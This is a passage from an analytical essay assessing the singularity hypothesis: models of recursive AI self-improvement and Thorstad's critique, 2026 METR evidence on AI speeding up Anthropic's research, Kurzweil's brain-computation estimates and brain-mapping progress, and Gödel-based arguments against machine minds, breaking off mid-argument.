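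| Feedback | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 12.3 |
| p = 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 148 |
| p = 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite after 10 years |

When p is below 1, intelligence grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls. With p at 0.5, growth falls from 10% a year to under 3% after 50 years. When p equals 1, growth stays at 10% and the curve is exponential. When p is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and the curve is hyperbolic and reaches infinity on a definite date. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires p to stay above 1 only until machines are far ahead of people.

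Exponential growth in intelligence may be too slow to produce the singularity its proponents describe. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years.

Bostrom's model is a version of the same equation. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied to the system, which he calls optimisation power, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If design effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, p is 1. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as 1/I, so that each unit gets easier to add as the system gets smarter. In that case p is 2 and, on Thorstad's account, intelligence becomes infinite in 18 months.

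If the research effort a system supplies grows as I^a, and the effort needed for each further 1% of improvement grows as I^b, then p = 1 + a − b. A positive b means that ideas get harder to find as intelligence rises, but growth still explodes if a is larger than b. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.5, doubling a system's intelligence doubles the research it does, while the next 1% takes only 41% more effort. Progress therefore speeds up even as ideas keep getting harder to find.

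### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the claim that a long period of exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence would follow, which he argues is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence from its defenders.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked: the easy discoveries are made first, and the ones that remain are harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip designers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen, and companies made up the difference with more people and money. Thorstad adds that replacing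 human researchers with machines won't remove the problem, because machines would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

Bottlenecks could also slow the loop. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Some of the slow parts are physical, such as mining materials, building chip factories and generating power. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

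Fast growth often flattens out, too. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that extended the hyperbolic growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect about 11 billion people in 2100.

Thorstad's last reason is that improvements in hardware bring much smaller improvements in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

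The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem. Elo points measure players' strength in those games, and every additional 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by about ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds, so the problem of units arises here too. The argument from the 33 million figure is stronger, since it's hard to think of any useful measure of intelligence on which that figure would be right.

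Thorstad finds surprisingly little argument for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports it with a single comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He says Turing was only slightly better at design, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that growth continues over many rounds. The example also treats intelligence and design skill as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Chalmers can restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but it's not obvious that Turing's machines had any, or that Turing's own lead over the average person was small. These criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with almost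 no direct support from Chalmers.

Bostrom suggests, for example, that a system could improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress, or that one clever software insight could lead to superintelligence. Thorstad accepts that reading more would help but sees no reason to expect an intelligence explosion from it. He says the software suggestion merely restates the hope Bostrom is supposed to be defending.

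Thorstad's reply on Moore's law is less convincing. Bostrom argued that computing capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance fell as capacity rose. Thorstad answers that the effort rose eighteenfold, and concludes that hardware gains became more recalcitrant. But recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit, and the eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed for each doubling. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, the last doubling added about 1.5 million times as many transistors as the first for eighteen times the effort, so recalcitrance measured in transistors fell enormously. In the equation above, b is only about 0.2, so if chips did research in proportion to their transistors, p would be about 1.8 and growth would be explosive.

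Thorstad's point about hardware supports his conclusion if each doubling of transistors adds a fixed amount of intelligence. In that case, the effort needed for each unit of intelligence rose eighteenfold, and Bostrom's explosion fizzles out. The disagreement therefore depends on how much more useful research a machine does when its hardware doubles, which Moore's law doesn't measure.

In online comments on a summary of the paper by Harris, one critic objected that standard models of economic growth produce hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most kinds of work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. A defender replied that the paper never called diminishing returns decisive, and that anyone can overcome them by assuming stronger growth but must then argue for that assumption. Both seem to be right, since the critic describes a case where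 a exceeds b and the defender asks why we should expect it.

AI developers can often get around a bottleneck by replacing one input with another. If they run short of data, they can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. This makes AI research more flexible than a process with one fixed slow step, although better algorithms can't make up for a lack of chip factories indefinitely.

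### Can intelligence improve on its own?

Chollet made a different argument against the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He argued that a mind depends on a body, a culture and an environment, so improving the brain alone soon stops helping. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do very well, and children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities. Most people with exceptionally high IQs lead fairly ordinary lives, which Chollet took as evidence that circumstances limit what a brain can achieve. He also pointed out that no individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own. If it happens, a civilisation will do it, using tools and knowledge built up over generations.

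Chollet added that we already have systems that improve themselves. Science, for example, produces instruments and methods that make science more productive, yet in his view it advances at a roughly steady rate despite exponential growth in the number of scientists.

Yudkowsky replied soon afterwards that the brain matters far more than this suggests. Chimpanzees live on the same planet as we do but have not built a civilisation, and raising one in a human home doesn't give it human abilities. Differences in IQ between people are tiny compared with the gap between chimpanzees and humans, so they are weak evidence of what a much larger difference would do.

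This is a good answer to the claim that the environment sets a hard limit close to our own level. Chollet's claim about culture is also somewhat weaker now that developers train language models on a large share of what people have written. But a machine that starts with all of human culture still has to discover things nobody knows. The Go program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play at a superhuman level in days, without studying any human games, because it could simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games against itself. AI researchers can't simulate the results of training a large model, so they have to train it, which takes time and a great deal of computing power. The environment may well slow the loop without stopping it.

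Science has improved its own instruments and methods but hardly changed scientists' brains, so its steady progress is only weak evidence about machines that also redesign the minds doing the research.

A related worry is that more thinking adds disproportionately little foresight. In weather forecasting, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by two days. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends it by about twenty days, and a million times more accurate by about forty. If intelligence is mainly for predicting and planning, superhuman machines might not be much more capable than we are.

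This argument works for systems like the weather, and it gives us reason to doubt stories in which a superintelligence foresees every move its opponents will make. It applies much less to designing AI. An engineer who can't predict how air will swirl around a wing can still test the wing in a wind tunnel and choose a shape whose performance doesn't depend on the details of the airflow. AI researchers can likewise try many designs and keep whichever works, and a machine that ran better experiments could make faster progress without predicting further ahead.

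### The evidence from 2026

Until recently, AI hardly sped up AI research, so nobody could observe the effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did in earlier years, although AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. More code isn't the same as more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, but he had to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

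In a public report in August, Anthropic claimed that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where it called a speedup of more than two times plausible. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public wording was only narrowly accurate.

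METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but regards that figure as very uncertain. Other factors, such as new hiring or a research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they can't explain why it has lasted.

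METR's researchers had reasons to expect a different result. In a summary published in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they explain that diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power would make a clear acceleration surprising. Thorstad argues from roughly the same reasons, so the result is some evidence against his view.

It is harder to say how much this counts for. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. "Twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index is worth as much at the top as at the bottom, which nobody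 has shown. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and these are probably the tasks on which developers can most easily improve their models.

Even if the pace did double, it took far more than a doubling of research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
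2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so the match offers little reassurance. On Cotra's figures, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, a steep diminishing return of the kind Thorstad describes. She still thinks the process could compound extremely rapidly, because better models may increase the labour faster than the ideas run out. The extrapolation she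 calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year.

That extrapolation goes well beyond what METR measured. If the pace doubles once and then stays constant, the index follows a steeper straight line. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising because AI keeps improving AI. In a July post on METR's website, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper on whether this feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Past accelerations can have simpler causes, since a new type of model can steepen the curve once without this feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight-line and hyperbolic fits in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

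METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

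On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent, but the announcement is partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

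The premise is uncertain rather than confused. Chalmers's wording is flawed, because "proportionate" has no definite meaning without a scale for intelligence, and "always" is too strong when physical limits must stop the growth somewhere. But an explosion doesn't depend on either word. It depends on whether better AI adds to the research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, and researchers can study both without deciding what intelligence is. The premise is less uncertain for the next few rounds than it was when Thorstad wrote. But Chalmers suggested that reaching superintelligence might take a hundred rounds, and one year of partly redacted data from one company is very little evidence about the later ones.

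## Can the human brain be treated as a computer of known power?

Chalmers's emulation argument requires only that people will be able, within centuries, to copy what a brain does. Kurzweil wants a date, so he estimates how many calculations the brain performs each second and works out when that much computing will be cheap. In *The Singularity Is Near* he settled on 10^16 calculations per second. He later lowered this to 10^14, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of the sequel.

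### From the retina to the whole brain

Kurzweil starts with a small part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, counts the computing that the imitation needs, and scales up. His best-known example comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, explains, scientists understand the retina unusually well, and programmers have written robot-vision software that does similar work. The calculation runs as follows:

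1. The retina detects edges and movement about ten million times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The part of the retina that does this work weighs about 0.02 grams. The brain weighs about 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much.
4. Multiplying 10^9 by 75,000 gives 7.5 × 10^13, or roughly 10^14.

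Kurzweil's 2005 book adds two more estimates. The engineer Lloyd Watts needed about 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. This task uses at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again suggests about 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons at the University of Texas took 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which gives 10^15 for a brain of 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil thought the agreement between these figures supported the method, and he adopted 10^16 to be safe.

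The third step in Moravec's calculation is the weakest, because weight is a crude measure of computing power. In *Brain limits*, Merkle scales by the number of nerve cells instead. The retina has about 10^8 and the brain has between 10^10 and 10^12, so the brain has only 100 to 10,000 times as many. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by this ratio gives 10^11 to 10^13. Merkle's own answer is ten times higher because he starts from a higher figure for the retina.

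Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. Kurzweil notes in *The Singularity is Nearer* that people without a fully working cerebellum can still direct their actions, though with more effort and worse coordination. An estimate that counts all neurons equally therefore depends mostly on a region that probably matters much less for reasoning than for movement. The Texas estimate even starts from the cerebellum. The agreement between the three estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them come from seeing, hearing or moving, and nobody had a working imitation of the parts that do mathematics.

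### Which details matter?

These figures are for what Kurzweil calls functional simulation, which reproduces what a brain region does without copying its cells. He thought that copying a particular person might take more. With 10^11 neurons and 1,000 connections each, the brain has 10^14 connections. If each can act 200 times a second, that makes 2 × 10^16 events per second, the figure Kurzweil gives for the brain in a talk published by Edge. Modelling each event in detail takes about 1,000 calculations, so he put the total at around 10^19 calculations per second.

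But Kurzweil's figure of 200 times a second is closer to a maximum than an average. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 signals cross connections in the brain each second, at least 30 times fewer than in Kurzweil's calculation. This estimate measures communication, so converting it to computation still requires guessing how much calculation each signal represents.

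In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain's performance. One is Moravec's. Another counts signals crossing connections and allows between 1 and 100 operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. A third uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The fourth, which he discusses only briefly, is based on communication within the brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that a requirement above 10^21 was unlikely. He also warned that none of the methods directly gives the minimum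 computing power required.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) asked a slightly different question, which was how much computing power it would take to run a copy of a human brain. They made estimates for several levels of detail, without claiming to know which level is the right one. The table lists some of their estimates alongside the others.

| Detail assumed to matter | Operations per second | Estimate |
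|---|---|---|
| What each region does | 10^14 to 10^15 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
| Signals crossing connections | 10^13 to 10^17 | Carlsmith |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Detailed model of each connection | 10^19 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
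| Concentrations of chemicals in the cells | 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | Sandberg and Bostrom |

The last row is almost certainly more than anyone needs, because a brain that depended on the exact path of every molecule could hardly work reliably in a warm, wet skull. The rows above it are harder to rule out. Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, argues that a single neuron processes information in a vastly more complex way than a transistor, and that neuroscientists keep discovering further complications. A 2021 finding by David Beniaguev and colleagues supports him: an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the output of one realistic model of a cortical neuron.

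Still, a complicated part may do a simple job. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would take a supercomputer, but a few lines of code can do the same sums. Loeb's argument shows that neurons shouldn't be counted as if they were transistors, but not how much of their complexity a machine would have to reproduce.

### How the number affects the date

Kurzweil argued in 2005 that errors in estimating the brain's computing power hardly matter. If the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, the singularity would come about eight years later. A factor of a million would delay it by 15 years, and a factor of a billion by 21. These delays are short because he expected the price of computing to fall faster and faster. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a list of points from the 2024 book, says the computing that a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen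 months. If that rate stayed constant, the delays would be 13, 27 and 40 years. Delays that long would matter a great deal to a forecast of 2045, though little to one that only expects a singularity within centuries.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the 2005 book how Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity depends on his brain estimate. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. At that price, if the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's purchases would provide 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as ten billion human brains at 10^16 each. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and he placed the singularity then because one year's purchases would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

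The price of computing has fallen more slowly than Kurzweil projected. In 2005 he projected that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from 2022, provides very roughly 10^14 low-precision operations per second for each $1,000, so his projection was too high by a factor of about a hundred. He has also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of a hundred, to 10^14, and by that estimate $1,000 does buy computing power equal to a brain's. He may not have lowered it to rescue his projection. According to the Live Forever Club list, he had already argued for 10^14 in a 1993 debate with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and two of the three estimates he made from brain regions in 2005 pointed to that figure. But the new estimate seems to drop his old safety margin, which is a poor reason for extra confidence.

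If $1,000 bought 10^14 in 2023 and the amount doubles every sixteen months, it will buy about 10^19 in 2045, ten million times less than the old projection. On the lower brain estimate, a trillion dollars would still buy ten thousand times the capacity of all human brains, rather than a billion times.

The science writer Adam Becker doubts that prices will keep falling for so long. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, he points out, as Thorstad does, that transistors are nearing the size of atoms. He also quotes Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who helped invent the current type of transistor, who says that the cost per transistor has recently gone up. Kurzweil expects another technology to replace transistors, as they replaced vacuum tubes, and writes that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing in 2024 as in 2005. These claims about cost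 can both be true so far, because designers have been getting more useful arithmetic out of each transistor by building chips specially for AI. They can't do that forever, so Kurzweil's forecast depends on a successor to the silicon transistor arriving before 2045.

### Pattern recognisers

A fast computer needs a program, and Kurzweil proposes one in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). He concentrates on the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which evolved with mammals and makes up about 80% of the human brain. In the Fortune interview *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he describes the neocortex as about 300 million copies of one module, each with roughly 100 neurons. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and all run the same algorithm.

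The modules form a hierarchy. When someone reads, the lowest ones recognise strokes, higher ones recognise letters made of those strokes, and still higher ones recognise words. Information also travels downwards. After the letters A, P, P and L, the module for "apple" makes the module for E more sensitive, so it will recognise even a smudged E. This would explain why people often fail to notice a misprint. Kurzweil thinks the same process, repeated through enough levels, also accounts for abstract ideas.

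His figures imply 30 billion neurons in the neocortex, about twice as many as researchers have counted, but this hardly affects the theory. The idea of a common algorithm has some experimental support. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and cells there began to respond to the orientation of lines, much as cells in the visual cortex do. The same kind of tissue can evidently learn different jobs, but this doesn't show that it performs one simple operation everywhere, still less that recognising patterns is enough for planning or choosing what to do.

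Kurzweil (2001) himself stressed in *One Half of an Argument* that the brain consists of hundreds of regions with different types of neurons and different patterns of connection. He can reconcile this with the later theory by saying that most of the variety lies outside the neocortex. But then a copy of the neocortex would not be a copy of a person. *Will our children become cyborgs?* raises this problem about the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and takes up about 1% of the brain. The paper argues that people can't decide anything without this system.

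### The genome argument

Kurzweil argues from the size of the genome that the brain's design is simple enough to understand. Human DNA has about three billion pairs of letters at two bits each, which he rounds to 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* he says that routine compression shrinks it to 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word took up. By 2010 he put the figure at 50 million bytes. He assigned about half of that to the brain and compared that half to a million lines of code.

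The compression claim is doubtful. Repeated stretches of DNA differ in detail, and the best programs reduce the human genome by only about a fifth without losing information. Kurzweil's total is much more plausible if one leaves out DNA that seems to have no function. Comparisons between mammals suggest that around 8% of the human genome is functional, or about 60 million bytes.

The biologist P. Z. Myers (2010) attacked the argument in a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, after press reports that Kurzweil expected to reverse-engineer the brain within a decade or so. Myers objected that the genome specifies proteins, not a program for a brain. These proteins fold, interact and respond to neighbouring cells as the embryo develops, and he argued that no one can work out the finished brain from the sequence without understanding this process. Kurzweil replied that he had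 never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He said that scientists would study the brain itself, and that he used the genome only to show how much information the brain's design could contain.

This answer rebuts the cruder reading but not Myers's main point. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, which was also a problem for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Here the machine is a living cell and the chemistry it relies on. A short genome can produce a brain because that chemistry already carries out many steps that a programmer would have to simulate or replace. A short description may also be hard to discover. A few lines of code can draw the endlessly detailed Mandelbrot set, but someone who saw only the picture might never guess the formula.

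Kurzweil has a stronger case when he says that learning supplies most of what is in an adult brain. He estimates that an adult brain holds thousands of trillions of bytes, millions of times more than the genome. Language models are similar, since the code that trains one is tiny compared with the billions of numbers it ends up with. The genome argument therefore gives some reason to expect that a fairly simple learning system could become intelligent, but not that copying a particular adult brain would be easy, because almost all of the information in that brain did not come from the genome.

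### Software and the complexity brake

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had attacked the whole approach in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He argued that hardware improves exponentially but software does not. Large programs are brittle, and people can't make them do complicated things without crashes or security holes, which faster chips would not fix.

Kurzweil replied that complex software already landed aircraft and monitored patients in intensive care. In 1985 a speech-recognition program cost $5,000 and recognized 1,000 words, while in 2001 a far more accurate one cost $50 and recognized 100,000. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulty of today's task. He gave the example of the human genome in 1985, when biochemists had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it and many thought the rest would take centuries.

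Yet Kurzweil's own estimates partly support Lanier's case. He thought programmers' productivity doubled every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled every year. At those rates, over 25 years productivity would rise about 18-fold and computing power per dollar about 33-million-fold. He hoped to close the gap by studying the brain and by using programs that organise themselves through learning, which he expected to be less brittle than hand-written rules. He predicted that $1,000 would buy hardware to match the brain by 2020, and that the software would exist by around 2030.

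Lanier also objected to treating people as only patterns of information, an attitude he called "cybernetic totalism". He worried that people who think this way will lower their standards until a machine seems intelligent. Kurzweil rejected the label but agreed with Lanier that subjective experience matters. He added that no instrument could detect it without relying on philosophical assumptions. If so, even a correct figure for calculations per second cannot establish the mind claim.

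Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves (2011) made a more specific objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which they called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and elaborate theory they need to get any further, so understanding slows down even as instruments improve. Allen and Greaves also thought that nobody could write the software for a singularity without first understanding the foundations of human cognition.

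In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen that the brain cannot consist of trillions of individually designed circuits, because the genome is too small to specify them, so it must repeat a limited number of designs. This counts against the suggestion that scientists will have to explain every circuit separately. But progress could still be slow, because a repeated design may be very hard to understand, and researchers would also have to find out how learning has changed each copy.

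### The state of brain mapping

The best test of the complexity brake is a very small nervous system. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, there is still no full emulation that researchers accept. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how experience changes them. It also leaves out chemical signals that travel outside the wiring. When Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one by one in 2023, the signals often did not spread as expected from the wiring. Computing power is not the obstacle, since a laptop could run any plausible model of 302 cells.

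Research on the fruit fly has been more encouraging for Kurzweil's side. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues then built a simulation in which all the neurons follow the same simple rule and differ mainly in how they are connected. It correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. Wiring alone can therefore explain some simple behaviour, but the simulation is far from a fly that learns and behaves like the original.

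In 2025 the MICrONS project, in which Allen's brain institute was a partner, published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The map covers about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The project also recorded some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what neurons do with how they connect. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of the mapped tissue.

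Kurzweil would answer figures like these with his story of the genome project, which looked hopeless but finished on time because progress was exponential. The number of neurons in the largest complete adult wiring diagram rose from 302 in 1986 to 139,255 in 2024, doubling about every four years and four months. A human brain, with around 86 billion neurons, is another 19 doublings away. At the same pace, scientists would finish a human diagram early in the next century. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and better microscopes and AI that traces neurons automatically could greatly speed up the work. But the pace so far is much slower than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil claimed for brain scanning in 2001.

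A wiring diagram would be only part of what brain emulation requires. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, reassesses the field since Sandberg and Bostrom's study and divides the work into mapping the brain's structure, recording its activity and building working models. Research on the worm suggests that progress in mapping does not guarantee progress in recording or modelling.

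### AI without a copied brain

The leading AI systems of 2026 do not depend on any of these maps. They use artificial neural networks, which Kurzweil describes as "at least roughly" modelled on mammalian brains. The resemblance is loose. The networks consist of many simple units and learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them, but engineers arrived at the details by trying what worked on computers. Kurzweil was right that learning systems would avoid much of the brittleness Lanier complained about. He was wrong to expect so much of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, although he did say in 2001 that this was not the only route. Allen and Greaves were further from the truth on this point. They expected a theory of cognition to come first, but developers have built systems that write essays and prove theorems without one.

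The performance claim can therefore be true even if Kurzweil's picture of the brain is badly wrong. His estimates still have some use as a rough yardstick. On Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations per second, a person performs about 10^24 operations in their first 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, twenty times as many, yet GPT-4 still fell well short of an educated adult. The brain may learn far more efficiently, or it may really perform 10^18 operations per second, in which case GPT-4's training used only a fraction of the computation in a human upbringing. We can't tell which from this comparison. The Frontier supercomputer, at 10^18 operations per second in 2023, had ten thousand times the power that Kurzweil now assigns to the brain, so if his number is right, software has been a harder problem than hardware for some time.

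Other parts of the singularity thesis still depend on the brain. Chalmers's emulation argument requires a way to copy a brain, and Kurzweil's merger requires a way to connect one to a computer in great detail. Kurzweil expects tiny robots to enter living brains in the early 2040s and copy the data that make up a person's memories and personality. Becker objects that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living human brain, and no increase in computing per dollar will by itself provide a method.

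## Is there a proof that no computer can equal the human mind?

The difficulty of copying a brain doesn't rule out other routes to machine intelligence. Some critics go further and have tried to prove that no computer can match the human mind, or at least none that people could build in a realistic amount of time. One argument starts from a theorem of logic, another from the mathematics of complex systems, and a third from the time it takes to learn from data. If any of them worked, the debates about growth rates and dates would hardly matter.

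### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, explicit enough for a computer to apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers.

Gödel gave each formula a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then write an arithmetical statement, now called the system's Gödel sentence, that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved this sentence, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts the sentence. A consistent system therefore can't prove its Gödel sentence, which makes the sentence true. Gödel also showed that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

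In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned the theorem against machines:

1. If a person's mind is a computer, some formal system F can prove exactly the arithmetic that the person can prove.
2. F is consistent, so it can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. The person can see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that F can't, and F does not capture the person's mind after all.

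Lucas put no limits on F, so the argument would rule out every computer.

Critics usually attack premise 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that F's Gödel sentence is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that much too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. A system that matched everything a person can do in arithmetic might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody can tell whether something that complicated is consistent just by looking at it. People have misjudged much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on a handful of axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

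In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence that says Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas had a different kind of mind from the rest of us.

### Penrose's two arguments

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Tieszen (2009), in *Penrose on Minds and Machines*, summarises him as holding there that computation can't fully explain human cognition even in principle. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to close the gap in Lucas's argument. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found two separate arguments in *Shadows of the Mind*.

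Penrose's first argument is that we could check F piece by piece. If F captures our reasoning, we can see that each of its axioms is true, and we would hardly rely on rules of inference that we found "fundamentally dubious". So we can see that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, and therefore consistent. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and answers yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original program, in which case we have no way to check them.

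Neuroscientists could perhaps discover which system we are by examining the brain, but they would be using their eyes and instruments. A computer with cameras could also learn facts about itself that it couldn't derive by pure reasoning, so Penrose can't draw a contradiction from this.

Chalmers thinks the second argument is much better. In simplified form, it runs:

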